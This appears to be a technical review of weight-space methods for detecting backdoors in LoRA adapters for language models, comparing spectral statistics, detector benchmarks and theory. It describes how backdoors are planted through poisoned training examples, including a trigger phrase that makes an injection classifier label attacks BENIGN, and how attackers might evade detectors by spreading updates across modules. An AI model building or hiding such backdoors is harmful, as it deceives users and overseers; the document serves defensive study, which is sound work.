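# Singular-value and spectral signatures of backdoors in low-rank weight updates

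## Low-rank adapters, backdoors and what singular values measure

A low-rank adapter, or LoRA adapter, is a small file of weight changes that customises a large neural network for a task, a visual style or a subject. The user loads it alongside the original network, called the base model, which stays unchanged. People share adapters freely. The public repository Hugging Face held more than 10,000 by January 2024, according to *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024), and *Adapters as Data* (2026) puts the number in public repositories at hundreds of thousands.

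An adapter from an unknown source may contain a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Researchers disagree on whether installing a backdoor leaves a measurable mark in the weight changes that ordinary adapters lack. Most of the proposed marks are statistics of singular values, the scaling factors in a standard matrix factorisation called the singular value decomposition.

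### The update ΔW = (α/r)BA

Language models are mostly transformers, networks built from a stack of similar layers. Each layer has attention projections (the query, key, value and output matrices, which move information between positions in the text) and MLP projections, which process each position separately. Full fine-tuning changes every entry of these matrices. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing each matrix W₀ and training a correction beside it:

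h = W₀x + ΔWx, where ΔW = (α/r)BA

Here x is the vector that enters the matrix and h the vector that leaves it. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B is a d × r matrix and A an r × k matrix. The trainer chooses the rank r, which is far smaller than d or k, and α is a constant that scales the update. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so ΔW is initially zero and the adapted model is identical to the base. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues adapted only the query and value matrices with r = 4, which cut the stored file from 350 GB to 35 MB.

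An adapter contains one low-rank update for each matrix, or module, that it modifies. The adapters in Lelle (2026), *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, cover seven modules in each of 28 layers, for a total of 196 updates per file. A backdoor's signature could be concentrated in one update or spread thinly across all of them.

A rank-r adapter's update ΔW has at most r non-zero singular values. Multiplying x by A produces r numbers, and the update's contribution to the output is the sum of B's r columns weighted by those numbers. That contribution therefore always lies in a space of at most r dimensions, and a matrix has as many non-zero singular values as its outputs have independent dimensions. In a rank-16 update to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, for example, at most 16 of the 4,096 singular values are non-zero.

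### A backdoored adapter and the person who downloads it

Sun and colleagues define a backdoored model as one that gives its normal output when the trigger is absent from the input and the attacker's chosen output, the payload, when the trigger is present. Attackers usually install a backdoor by poisoning the training data with examples that pair the trigger with the payload. The poisoning rate is the share of such examples in the training data.

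Lelle built an adapter of this sort for Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct, a small open language model. The adapter is meant to label a user's prompt INJECTION if it tries to hijack an application built on a language model, and BENIGN otherwise. Lelle added 25 poisoned training examples to 546 clean ones. Each poisoned example was a real injection prompt labelled BENIGN, with the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" in front (RFCs are the numbered documents that define internet standards). After training, the adapter let through every injection prompt in the test set that carried the phrase. On the ordinary test set, it scored 95.7 per cent accuracy and caught 91.7 per cent of injections, matching a clean adapter from the same training set-up on both measures, so the standard evaluation did not reveal the backdoor.

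Someone who downloads such a file has its weights and the base model, and can run any input through the two together, but has neither the training data nor the trigger. Guessing the trigger works only if the guess is close to the real one. Lelle's adapter let through 92 per cent of injections when the prefix cited a different RFC with a section number, about 20 per cent when it cited other technical standards in the same format, and 3 per cent when it was a random rare phrase. A second trigger, built on an "admin token" phrase, did not generalise to any of the other categories of prefix that Lelle tried.

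Running the model is also slow. Testing Lelle's 21 prefixes on 60 injection prompts takes 1,260 generations for one adapter, whereas computing a statistic over all 196 of its updates took less than a second on one processor thread. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) address the same problem for a whole repository in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*. Their standard example is an adapter that prints "HACKED" whenever the input contains the token "cf". A test that finds it without knowing either string has to work from the weights. Like others who study natural marks, they assume that the attacker did not train the adapter to evade the detector. An attacker who did might spread the malicious update over more modules or more directions, a problem they leave open.

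### Singular values and the statistics built on them

Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces. For an update of rank at most r it reads:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Each vₖ is a unit vector in the input space and each uₖ is a unit vector in the output space, and the vectors in each set are perpendicular to one another. For each k, the update multiplies the input's component along vₖ by the singular value σₖ and adds the result to the output along uₖ. The singular values, ordered σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σᵣ ≥ 0, form the spectrum, and u₁ and v₁ together form the top singular direction.

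Detectors summarize a spectrum with a few numbers that measure its size or shape. The table below lists the main ones and their values for two made-up spectra of rank 4.

| Statistic | Formula | Spectrum (8, 2, 1, 1) | Spectrum (4.18, 4.18, 4.18, 4.18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | σ₁ | 8 | 4.18 |
| Frobenius norm | √(Σσᵢ²) | 8.37 | 8.37 |
| Energy concentration | σ₁ / Σσᵢ | 0.67 | 0.25 |
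| Stable rank | Σσᵢ² / σ₁² | 1.09 | 4 |
| Spectral entropy | −Σpᵢ ln pᵢ, with pᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ | 0.98 nats | 1.39 nats |

The Frobenius norm measures the overall size of the update and also equals the square root of the sum of the squared entries of ΔW. Both updates have the same Frobenius norm, so if inputs pointed evenly in every direction, both would change the layer's output by the same amount on average. In the first update, a unit input along v₁ changes the output by 8, and one along v₄ changes it by 1. In the second, the change is the same size for every input direction the update responds to, so there is no single top singular direction.

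Energy concentration is the first singular value's share of the total, which is two thirds in the lopsided spectrum and a quarter in the even one. The name is a little misleading, because "energy" in this field usually means squared singular values and the formula uses plain ones. With squared values, the first direction of the lopsided spectrum holds 64 of 70, or 91 per cent. Stable rank is the reciprocal of that squared share and roughly counts the directions that matter, about one in the lopsided spectrum and four in the even one. Spectral entropy measures how evenly the total is spread across the singular values. In nats, the unit of entropy under the natural logarithm, it is zero when one direction has everything and ln r when all r are equal. *Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) also uses the exponential of this entropy, under the name effective rank, which is 2.67 for the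 lopsided spectrum and 4 for the even one.

These ranges depend on r, so raw values from different ranks are not directly comparable. From rank 4 to rank 16, the lowest possible energy concentration, 1/r, falls from 0.25 to 0.06, and the highest possible entropy rises from 1.39 to 2.77 nats.

Two detectors use kurtosis but compute it over different values. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance, and it is high when a few values lie far from the rest. Subtracting 3, its value for a normal distribution, gives excess kurtosis. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues compute kurtosis over all the entries of ΔW, where a high value indicates a few unusually large weights. Pitzalis and colleagues compute the excess kurtosis of the singular values. This is −0.72 for (8, 2, 1, 1) and undefined for the flat spectrum, whose variance is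 zero. With only four singular values it cannot exceed about −0.67, so it is not very informative at low ranks. The kurtosis of the entries also depends on the directions u and v, so it can differ between two updates with identical spectra, for example if one writes to a few coordinates and the other to all.

### Judging a statistic: AUROC

A statistic helps screen for backdoors if backdoored adapters tend to score higher or lower on it than benign ones. The common measure of this is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored adapter scores above a randomly chosen benign one. An AUROC of 1 means that every backdoored adapter scores above every benign one, and 0.5 is chance. Lelle's main collection has 30 backdoored and 4 benign adapters, so AUROC there is the share of the 120 possible pairs in which the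 backdoored adapter scores higher.

Pitzalis and colleagues prefer AUROC because it measures how far the two groups separate without fixing a threshold, but a screener needs a threshold. A perfect AUROC against four benign adapters does not show where a fifth would fall, and Lelle makes the same reservation about the size of the clean group. When Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues test single statistics, they report the larger of AUROC and one minus AUROC, because a backdoor can raise a statistic in one base model and lower it in another. A score on that scale cannot fall below 0.5, and in a small sample pure noise will land somewhat above that.

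### Why the statistics use ΔW and not B and A

The file stores B and A, but measuring them directly can mislead because different pairs can have the same product BA. For example, multiplying every entry of B by 10 and dividing every entry of A by 10 leaves BA unchanged, so the model behaves identically on every input. The ratio of B's norm to A's norm, however, grows a hundredfold.

The same holds for mixing. Take any invertible r × r matrix G and replace B by BG and A by G⁻¹A. Then

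(BG)(G⁻¹A) = B(GG⁻¹)A = BA

and ΔW has not moved, although each column of the new B may be a blend of all the old ones. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) contains this derivation with the factor α/r in place, together with the general rule that any quantity defined on ΔW alone is the same for every such pair. Singular values, and all the statistics above, are quantities of that kind.

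Individual columns of B have no fixed meaning, because many pairs of B and A give the same ΔW. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, proves that deleting one rank component (a column of B and its matching row of A) can change ΔW by any amount from ΔW's smallest singular value upwards, depending only on which of these pairs the file holds. The paper is mainly about gradients, and it shows that rescaling can put the components in any order of gradient size without changing the model's predictions.

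This matters when training a classifier on adapter files. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, collected 10,177 image adapters, each trained on photographs of one person, and tried to predict 40 facial attributes of that person from the weights. Three standard networks given the raw entries of B and A reached AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.61. A network given the singular values and directions of ΔW reached 0.90, as did an older design whose architecture respects the symmetry. The arbitrary choice of factors kept the standard networks from finding most of the information in the files.

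Lelle's candidates include one factor-level statistic, the logarithm of the ratio of B's norm to A's. It may be informative when all the adapters come from the same training script, because B always starts at zero and A at random values of a similar size. But anyone can change it to any value after training without changing the adapter's behaviour.

The update also includes the factor α/r. It cancels out of energy concentration, entropy, stable rank and kurtosis, but it directly multiplies the largest singular value and the Frobenius norm. Lelle trains with α and r both equal to 16, so the factor is 1. Rank-stabilised LoRA, a variant described in *Decoupled Smart Contract Audits* (2026), scales by α/√r instead, which gives 4 with the same settings. Two adapters with identical B and A would therefore differ fourfold in norm if they used different scaling rules. The formulas as written by Puertolas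 Merenciano and colleagues and by Pitzalis and colleagues omit the factor, which doesn't matter as long as all the adapters being compared share α and r. Even with correct scaling, benign adapters vary a great deal in size. Among the public ones in *Audit Before You Merge* (2026), a mathematics adapter has a total norm of 16.62 and a code adapter 1.73.

### Getting the singular values from an r × r matrix

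Forming ΔW in full and then computing its singular value decomposition would be wasteful, since a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has nearly 17 million entries per module. Puertolas Merenciano, Pitzalis, Han and their respective colleagues all use an exact shortcut instead.

It rests on QR factorisation, which splits a tall matrix into a factor Q, whose columns have length one and stand at right angles to one another, and a small square factor R. Apply it to B and to the transpose of A:

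B = Q_B R_B and Aᵀ = Q_A R_A

Substituting these into the product gives

BA = Q_B (R_B R_Aᵀ) Q_Aᵀ = Q_B M Q_Aᵀ

where M = R_B R_Aᵀ is only r × r. Multiplying by Q_B on the left and Q_Aᵀ on the right changes which directions the matrix connects but not how much it stretches them. The singular values of M are therefore exactly the non-zero singular values of BA, padded with zeros if BA has rank below r. Multiply them by α/r and they are those of ΔW. If the directions are wanted too, take the decomposition M = UΣVᵀ and compute Q_B U and Q_A V.

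Han and colleagues estimate that this calculation takes on the order of (d + k)r² + r³ operations, compared with dkr for forming the product. At rank 16 on a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, that is about 2 million operations instead of 268 million. The exception is the kurtosis of the entries, which M does not determine, so Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues compute it from the reconstructed update.

### The older "spectral signatures"

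The phrase "spectral signature" already had a meaning in backdoor research. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) used it for a trace in a network's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing an input. The paper's method for finding poisoned training examples starts by training a classifier on the suspect data. For each label, it runs every training example with that label through the network and records the example's activations at a late layer as one row of a matrix. It subtracts the average row from every row, finds the matrix's top singular direction, and scores each example by the square of its component along that direction. It then discards the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples expected, and trains again from scratch.

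The method works because the examples under a poisoned label form two groups, many clean ones and a few with the trigger, and the network learns to separate them. Tran and colleagues prove that the top singular direction distinguishes the groups when the squared distance between their averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² bounds the spread within each group and ε is the poisoned share. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, 250 poisoned images were enough to make a network misclassify more than 90 per cent of triggered test images. In one case, where planes with an added pixel were labelled "bird", the poisoned images raised the largest singular value from 1,194 to 1,613. After removal and retraining, the error rate on triggered images came within 1 per cent of a clean network's.

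Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, 2026) applied the spectral signature method to models of program code and found that the usual settings were not the best in two thirds of their attack scenarios.

Tran's 2018 method needs the training data, so a person who has only a downloaded adapter cannot use it. Tran's matrix has a row for every example, which means a small group of odd examples can stand out as a direction of its own. ΔW combines the effects of all the training data on one weight matrix, without a separate row for each example. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues cite the 2018 work as part of the intuition for theirs. The analogy is reasonable, but the 2018 theorem does not cover weight updates, and the method's success on images is no evidence that a backdoor shows up in the spectrum of an adapter.

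### Four views of the mark

Researchers disagree about how a backdoor shows up in a low-rank update. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues hold that it concentrates the update in a few strong directions, and their detector looks for this in the attention modules of one fixed layer. Lelle found that concentration statistics performed close to chance, and instead associates backdoors with larger norms spread unevenly across many modules. Sun and colleagues choose no statistic in advance. They think the difference has to be learned from many labelled adapters, so they train a classifier, PEFTGuard, on raw weights from their public collection, PADBench. A sceptical view, which draws on work with other aims, is that ordinary fine-tuning leaves the same marks. Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026), in *Spectral Rank Certification for Foundation Model Adapters*, found in 26 public adapters that the number of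 directions standing out from noise is usually far below the nominal rank. *Watch the Weights* (2025) treats the top singular directions of a weight change as a record of whatever the fine-tuning taught, harmful or not.

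## The case that a backdoor concentrates the update in a few directions

An adapter for mathematics or dialogue has to adjust many outputs for many kinds of input, whereas a backdoor only has to recognise one feature and produce one response. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) use this contrast in *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, the first version of their detector paper, to argue that a backdoor is a simple mapping from trigger to response that dominates the weight update. They therefore expect a backdoored adapter to have a larger first singular value, a larger norm, higher energy concentration, lower spectral entropy and a few extreme weights. Pitzalis and colleagues also hypothesise that the update is concentrated because attackers often teach the backdoor with a few highly influential examples, and because the backdoor has to override the model's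 earlier behaviour, which clean tasks mostly extend.

The argument holds only if a few directions are enough to carry a backdoor and those directions outweigh everything else the adapter learned. Algebra supports the first claim quite well, while the second rests on measurements.

### A backdoor made of one direction

A language model gives each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a score called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose the attacker needs the payload token's logit to rise by m relative to that of the token the model would otherwise choose. Such a rise multiplies the odds of the payload token against the other token by eᵐ.

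Take a single module, and let x be the vector that enters it when the trigger is present. Let g be the direction in the module's output space that favours the payload, scaled so that a small change Δh in the output raises the payload's lead by gᵀΔh. Now let the update have only one singular direction, ΔW = σuvᵀ, where u and v have length one. The update adds σu(vᵀx) to the output, so the payload's lead grows by

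gᵀ(σuvᵀx) = σ · (vᵀx) · (gᵀu) = σtc

Here t = vᵀx is the trigger's component along v, and c = gᵀu is the payload's readout along u. The lead grows by at least m when

σ ≥ m / (tc)

With m = 10, t = 20 and c = 0.5, a singular value of 1 is enough, and it multiplies the odds in favour of the payload by about 22,000. For an ordinary input with a component of 0.5 along v, the shift is only 0.25, which multiplies the same odds by 1.28. The input direction v detects the trigger and the output direction u writes the payload, so the backdoor needs no other directions. An update containing only the backdoor would have an energy concentration of 1, a stable rank of 1 and an entropy of 0.

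The same inequality shows that σ need not be large, because doubling either t or c halves the σ required. A trigger that produces a strong and unusual internal signal can therefore work through a weak singular direction. The derivation is exact only if the module feeds the logits directly. Otherwise it is a first-order approximation, because the later layers are not linear.

### The smallest update that changes an output

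Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, put this reasoning on a general footing. They ask how small a change to one layer's weights can be if it has to produce a given change in the network's outputs. Let the columns of R be the vectors that enter the layer, one for each input, and let the columns of M be the changes needed in what the layer puts out. If the later layers are locally invertible, the smallest solution in Frobenius norm is

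ΔW* = M R⁺

where R⁺ is the pseudoinverse of R, the closest thing to an inverse that a non-square matrix has.

When there is one triggered input and the outputs for all the ordinary inputs must stay the same, M has a single non-zero column, d. If the input vectors are linearly independent, the formula reduces to a rank-one update. Its output direction u points along d, and its input direction v points along p, the part of the triggered vector orthogonal to all the ordinary vectors. Its only singular value is the length of d divided by the length of p. A rare token such as "cf" should therefore need only a small update if it leaves a large p, while a phrase that resembles ordinary text leaves a small p and needs a larger update.

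With more triggered inputs, Evans and Tanner show that the rank of the smallest update is at most the number of inputs whose outputs change, and at most the rank of R. The count alone can be too loose a bound to help. Lelle's adapter had 25 poisoned examples, which gives a bound of 25, but the adapter's rank was only 16. The formula gives a tighter result when every triggered input needs the same change d. M then has rank one, and so does ΔW*, however many triggered inputs there are. This is the best theoretical support for the "simple mapping" argument, and it applies most clearly to a short fixed payload. A payload of several tokens needs a different change at each position, so a long malicious passage may take up several directions.

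These are properties of the smallest update, but ordinary training does not minimize the update's size. Evans and Tanner tested the formula on a five-layer network by retraining one layer at a time until a chosen point changed class. No successful change was smaller than the theoretical minimum. With a light penalty on size, the trained changes were between 1.3 and 3.9 times the minimum. With a penalty a hundred times heavier, retraining still succeeded for two layers, and their changes were within about 7 per cent of the minimum. An adapter trained without such a penalty may be larger than necessary and spread over more directions.

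Evans and Tanner prove a looser bound for changes to any number of layers at once. A prediction with a lead of γ over its nearest rival can change only if the combined weight change is at least γ/(√2 L), where L limits how fast the outputs can change with the weights. In the final layer, L is the length of the incoming vector x. The bound then matches σ ≥ m/(tc) when t and c take their largest possible values, which are the length of x for t and √2 for c, because g is the difference between two unit coordinate vectors. If x had length 20, perfect alignment would lower the required σ in the example from 1 to 0.35.

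They also prove that access to more layers never raises the smallest total change needed. In a ten-layer linear network, the total change fell as they allowed retraining in more of the early layers. An attacker who adapts every layer therefore doesn't need to put the whole backdoor in one layer.

Looking only at the strongest directions is risky, because a direction's singular value can be a poor guide to its effect on a particular input. Evans and Tanner built image classifiers whose backdoor stays dormant until someone compresses the final layer by discarding its smallest singular values. On CIFAR-10, a VGG16 network at full rank sent 10.1 per cent of triggered images to the attacker's class, about what chance would give with ten classes. After compression from rank 10 to rank 8, it sent 96.2 per cent, so the two weakest directions had been suppressing the backdoor. However, Evans and Tanner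 trained the networks to behave this way, and the directions belong to a full weight matrix rather than an adapter's update.

### Size and alignment in Luong and Chen's threshold

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues cite a second theoretical paper, Luong and Chen's *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026), for the claim that backdoors dominate the update and leave a distinct geometry in the weights. That paper deals with the reverse situation, in which the base model already contains a backdoor, and with why fine-tuning a LoRA adapter on clean data usually fails to remove it.

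Luong and Chen analyse a linear classifier with inputs of length one. The poisoned base weights push triggered inputs towards the payload, while the clean update, multiplied by a scale s, pushes them towards the correct label. According to their proposition, the correct label wins whenever s exceeds

s* = (ρ_bd / (ρ_cl − ρ_tr)) · (σ_pre / σ_Δ)

σ_pre and σ_Δ are the largest singular values of the base weights and of the update. The other three quantities measure alignment, each as a share of the largest push possible. ρ_bd is the base weights' push towards the payload, ρ_cl is the update's push towards the correct label on clean input, and ρ_tr is how much of that push the trigger can take away. With made-up values of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and base weights whose largest singular value is 20 times the update's, s* is 50.

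The printed proof misapplies its assumption about the base weights. The assumption says that the push towards the payload is at least ρ_bd of the maximum, but the proof treats ρ_bd as an upper bound. The result still holds if ρ_bd is the exact share, or if ρ_bd is replaced by 1, which gives a higher threshold. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a smaller scale may also work.

Their experiments agree with the general picture. They tested LLaMA, a Meta language model, on a sentiment task with a rare-word trigger. The backdoor kept working as they scaled up an ordinary clean adapter, until its success rate dropped sharply. Very large scales also damaged normal accuracy. Their own training method, which makes the update larger and steers it away from the base model's main directions, reduced the attack's success rate from 100 to 2.3 per cent with little loss of accuracy.

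Size and alignment both matter for detection, because an update's effect is the product of the two, as in σtc. Luong and Chen did not measure the spectrum of any adapter that installs a backdoor, so their work is not evidence that such adapters concentrate the update in a few directions. In the clean adapters they did measure, the largest singular values were far below those of the base weights. The threshold concerns a clean update acting against a poisoned base model, and it sets no lower limit on the size of a backdoor that an attacker trains into an adapter.

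### The fixed-layer detector

The direct evidence comes from the detector that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues built. In its later version, it processes an adapter as follows.

1. It takes the factors B and A for the four attention projections (query, key, value and output) at layer 21.
2. It computes the singular values of each of the four updates and the kurtosis of its entries.
3. For each projection it records five statistics: the largest singular value, the Frobenius norm, energy concentration, spectral entropy and kurtosis. This gives 20 numbers per adapter.
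4. It standardises each number, using the means and spreads in a labelled calibration set for the same family of base models.
5. A logistic regression multiplies each standardised number by a learned weight, adds them up and converts the total into a probability that the adapter has a backdoor. The detector flags the adapter if the result exceeds a threshold chosen on part of the calibration set.

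The first, simpler version added the four updates together and computed five statistics from the sum. Adding matrices that have different functions can cancel or blur a pattern in one of them. Adding them also isn't always possible. In Llama-3.2-3B, the model they used, the key and value matrices have fewer rows than the query matrix, so the sum has no obvious meaning. Pitzalis and colleagues also combine query and value updates in one of their features, but only where the dimensions match.

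| | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| What the statistics describe | The sum of four attention updates | Each of the four updates separately |
| Numbers per adapter | 5 | 20 |
| Base models | Llama-3.2-3B | One each from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families |
| Calibration adapters | 400 benign, 100 backdoored | 400 benign, 100 backdoored |
| Test adapters | 50 benign, 50 backdoored | 50 benign, 50 backdoored |
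| Result | 97 per cent accuracy | Perfect separation |

The benign adapters in the first version's calibration set were trained on eight public datasets of instructions, reasoning problems, questions, code and language classification. Half of the backdoored adapters had a rare token as the trigger, and the other half had a phrase or pattern. The poisoning rate was 1, 3 or 5 per cent, so that the result would not depend on one strength of attack.

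The first version correctly classified 49 of the 50 benign test adapters and 48 of the 50 backdoored ones. The abstract in the conference listing of *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* gives the false positive rate as less than 2 per cent, though one in 50 is exactly 2. The later version made no errors in any of the three model families. That is a strong result for a linear rule with 20 inputs, but 50 benign adapters are too few to estimate the false positive rate precisely. With no false alarms in 50, the true rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, which would mean 600 false alarms in a repository of 10,000 benign adapters.

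### Which statistics separate the adapters

A detector's success is not enough to show that backdoors concentrate the spectrum, because some of its statistics measure other things. In the first version, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues take the learned weights as confirmation of their hypothesis, since kurtosis received 0.452 and energy concentration 0.353, together about 80 per cent of the total. But this kurtosis is taken over the update's entries and does not depend on the spectrum alone, so its high weight is not strong evidence for the hypothesis. Spectral entropy, which measures concentration directly, received the smallest weight, 0.042. This is not strong evidence against the hypothesis, because entropy and energy concentration overlap so much that a regression can put most of the weight on either one.

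The first version also works through one backdoored adapter, with a largest singular value of 8.5, an energy concentration of 0.92 and a Frobenius norm of 12.3. No matrix can have all three values. With a concentration of 0.92, the singular values add up to 8.5/0.92, or about 9.2, and the Frobenius norm can never be larger than that sum. The example illustrates the scoring procedure but is not evidence of how concentrated a real backdoored adapter is.

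The later version is more informative because it tests each statistic on its own. Energy concentration reached AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.83, compared with 0.57 to 0.61 for the Frobenius norm. With 50 adapters in each group, chance alone moves an AUROC by about 0.06 in either direction, so the norm results would be hard to tell from noise. In this benchmark, concentration is a much better guide to whether an adapter has a backdoor than the overall size of the update.

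However, these figures do not show whether backdoors make updates more or less concentrated, because each is the larger of AUROC and one minus AUROC. If backdoored adapters were usually less concentrated than benign ones, with a plain AUROC of 0.20, the reported figure would be 0.80. A range of 0.75 to 0.83 therefore supports the claim that backdoors change concentration, but does not establish that they increase it, which is what the argument from simple mappings predicts. The logistic regression can accommodate a reversal by learning a negative weight for one model family and a positive one for another, but the theory does not explain one, since nothing in the rank-one derivation would make the backdoored spectrum flatter.

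They also found no single statistic that was strongest for all three families. In a separate analysis of 2,104 adapters, they averaged each of the five statistics over all the updates in each file and compared the resulting profiles by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two profiles point the same way and negative when they point in opposing directions. Adapters for the same model family had an average similarity of 0.322, and adapters for different families had −0.154. Within a family, backdoored adapters shifted consistently away from benign ones. In every comparison between families, pairs of the same type (both backdoored or both benign) were more alike than mixed pairs, but the base model affected the profiles more than the backdoor did. They conclude that the shift depends on the family and that backdoored adapters do not form a universal cluster. The detector therefore needs a new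 labelled calibration set for each family, and their results do not support a rule such as "flag any adapter with a concentration above 0.8".

### Reading the payload from the top direction

One experiment gives more direct evidence about the mechanism than the AUROCs do. If the strongest direction of the update writes the payload, its output vector u₁ should point towards the payload's tokens. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues took u₁ from the update to the output projection at layer 21 in Llama-3.2-3B and projected it into token space to score every token in the vocabulary. They recorded the rank of the highest-scoring token from the "HACK" family, or 21 if none was in the top 20.

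| Adapters | Average rank of the first payload token |
|---|---|
| Benign | 21.0 |
| Backdoored, 1 per cent poisoning | 20.35 |
| Backdoored, 3 per cent poisoning | 9.59 |
| Backdoored, 5 per cent poisoning | 4.75 |

A single adapter can lower the average by at most 20 places, when the payload ranks first. So the payload must have appeared in the top 20 for at least 81 per cent of the adapters at 5 per cent poisoning, and for at least 57 per cent at 3 per cent. This is good evidence that a sufficiently strong backdoor can take over the update's leading direction, as predicted. The test depends on knowing the payload. A screener who doesn't know it could still print the top tokens and look for anything odd, but would not notice a payload made of ordinary words, such as the label BENIGN in Lelle's adapter.

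At 1 per cent poisoning, the average barely differs from that of the benign adapters, and this projection usually doesn't show the payload in the leading direction. Either those backdoors work through weaker directions, or later layers turn what they write to the network into the payload. The evidence for a dominant direction is therefore strong at 5 per cent and weak at 1 per cent. The benchmark contains adapters poisoned at both rates, so if the detector identifies the 1 per cent adapters as reliably as its perfect test score suggests, it must be using something other than a top direction that reveals the payload.

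### Clean training data and adapted layers

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues name the datasets behind the benign adapters, but they do not state which clean data they mixed with the triggered examples to make the backdoored ones, so something other than the trigger could separate the two groups. If all the backdoored adapters were trained on a single instruction dataset, or for a different number of steps, while the benign ones were trained on a mixture of datasets, the spectra could differ for reasons unrelated to the trigger. A linear rule with 20 inputs could exploit that difference. Held-out testing would not reveal the problem, because the test adapters would share the same difference.

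The payload readings show that the backdoor affects the weights, so a confound cannot be the whole explanation at the higher poisoning rates. It could still be for the adapters with 1 per cent poisoning. To settle the question, researchers could train a second adapter for each backdoored one, using the same clean examples, seed and number of steps but no trigger or payload, and check whether the detector still tells the two apart.

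The benign test adapters are also a narrow sample of the adapters people share. In the first version, they came from four of the eight calibration datasets: two of general instructions, one of school mathematics problems and one of reading-comprehension questions. The later version's test set has no adapters for code or classification either, although the abstract mentions both. Under this theory, adapters for narrow benign tasks are the most likely to resemble a backdoor. An adapter that only answers "positive" or "negative" also learns a simple mapping, so by the reasoning about M R⁺ it may need few directions.

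Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also trained the adapters at the layer the detector checks. In the first version, all the adapters target layer 21, and the later version likewise distinguishes the fine-tuned layer from layers without fine-tuning. They chose the layer because late layers separated the two groups best in their sweep, in which rank mattered less. But the updates at that layer have to contain the entire backdoor along with everything the adapter learned about its clean task, whereas Lelle's adapters have 196 updates across 28 layers. Evans and Tanner's result on multiple layers implies that an adapter trained on more layers could achieve the same behaviour with smaller changes in each.

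The benchmark therefore shows that a linear rule can recognise backdoors when they are confined to a known layer and the calibration adapters come from the same source. It is less clear whether the rule would work on adapters that other people trained in the usual way, across many layers. When Pitzalis and colleagues re-tested the five-statistic form of the detector on PADBench, its AUROCs were between 0.37 and 0.64.

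## The case that a backdoor raises norms across many modules

Language-model adapters usually modify many layers, so a backdoor can spread across them. Lelle compared backdoored and benign adapters of this kind and found that the updates in the backdoored ones were slightly larger and varied more in size.

### Thirty-four matched adapters

The 4 benign and 30 backdoored adapters in Lelle's main collection are all rank-16 versions of the same prompt-injection classifier. Lelle trained every adapter on the same 196 modules for 200 steps, with the same learning rate and clean examples. The training data for the backdoored adapters also included 15 to 24 poisoned examples, or 2.7 to 4.2 per cent of the total. Lelle trained three backdoored adapters, each with a different random seed, at each of the ten counts from 15 to 24.

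The poisoned examples were added to the full set of clean data, so the training set also contained the untriggered version of every triggered prompt, labelled INJECTION. Adapters trained with 15 poisoned examples let through 31 per cent of triggered test injections on average, and those trained with 24 let through 94 per cent.

Both groups learned the same task from the same clean data, so a consistent difference between them should come from the poisoned examples. That is an advantage over the fixed-layer benchmark, where the two groups may have had different clean data.

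### Nineteen statistics

Lelle computes four numbers for each module. The first is a size-normalised Frobenius norm,

n = ‖ΔW‖_F / √(dk)

where d and k are the numbers of rows and columns. This is the root-mean-square entry of the update, so it allows a fair comparison between large and small matrices. The average for the benign query projections is 1.64 × 10⁻⁴, which for a 1,536 × 1,536 matrix means a Frobenius norm of about 0.25. The other three numbers are spectral entropy, the participation ratio (another estimate of how many directions share the spectrum) and the logarithm of the ratio of B's norm to A's.

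Lelle then summarises these numbers over the attention modules, the MLP modules or all 196 modules, using the mean, maximum, minimum or standard deviation. The resulting 19 candidate statistics test three rival ideas: that a backdoor occupies a few directions, that it makes the updates larger, or that it changes B and A unequally.

| Statistic | AUROC | In backdoored adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the norm across all modules | 1.000 | Higher |
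| Mean norm, MLP modules | 0.992 | Higher |
| Mean attention norm divided by mean MLP norm | 0.992 | Lower |
| Mean norm, all modules | 0.983 | Higher |
| Mean spectral entropy, MLP modules | 0.917 | Lower |
| Mean norm, attention modules | 0.900 | Higher |
| Largest norm of any module | 0.892 | Higher |
| Standard deviation of the B-to-A ratio | 0.875 | Higher |
| Mean B-to-A ratio | 0.867 | Higher |
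| Mean spectral entropy, all modules | 0.808 | Lower |
| Mean participation ratio, all modules | 0.775 | Lower |
| Other concentration statistics | 0.52–0.64 | Mixed |

The best statistic measures how much the norm varies from module to module. It was higher in every backdoored adapter than in any benign one. The attention-to-MLP ratio is almost as good, with the expected order in 119 of 120 pairs. Usefully, it doesn't change when the whole adapter is multiplied by a constant. The B-to-A ratios add little independent evidence, since an adapter whose updates grow more will usually also have a larger B.

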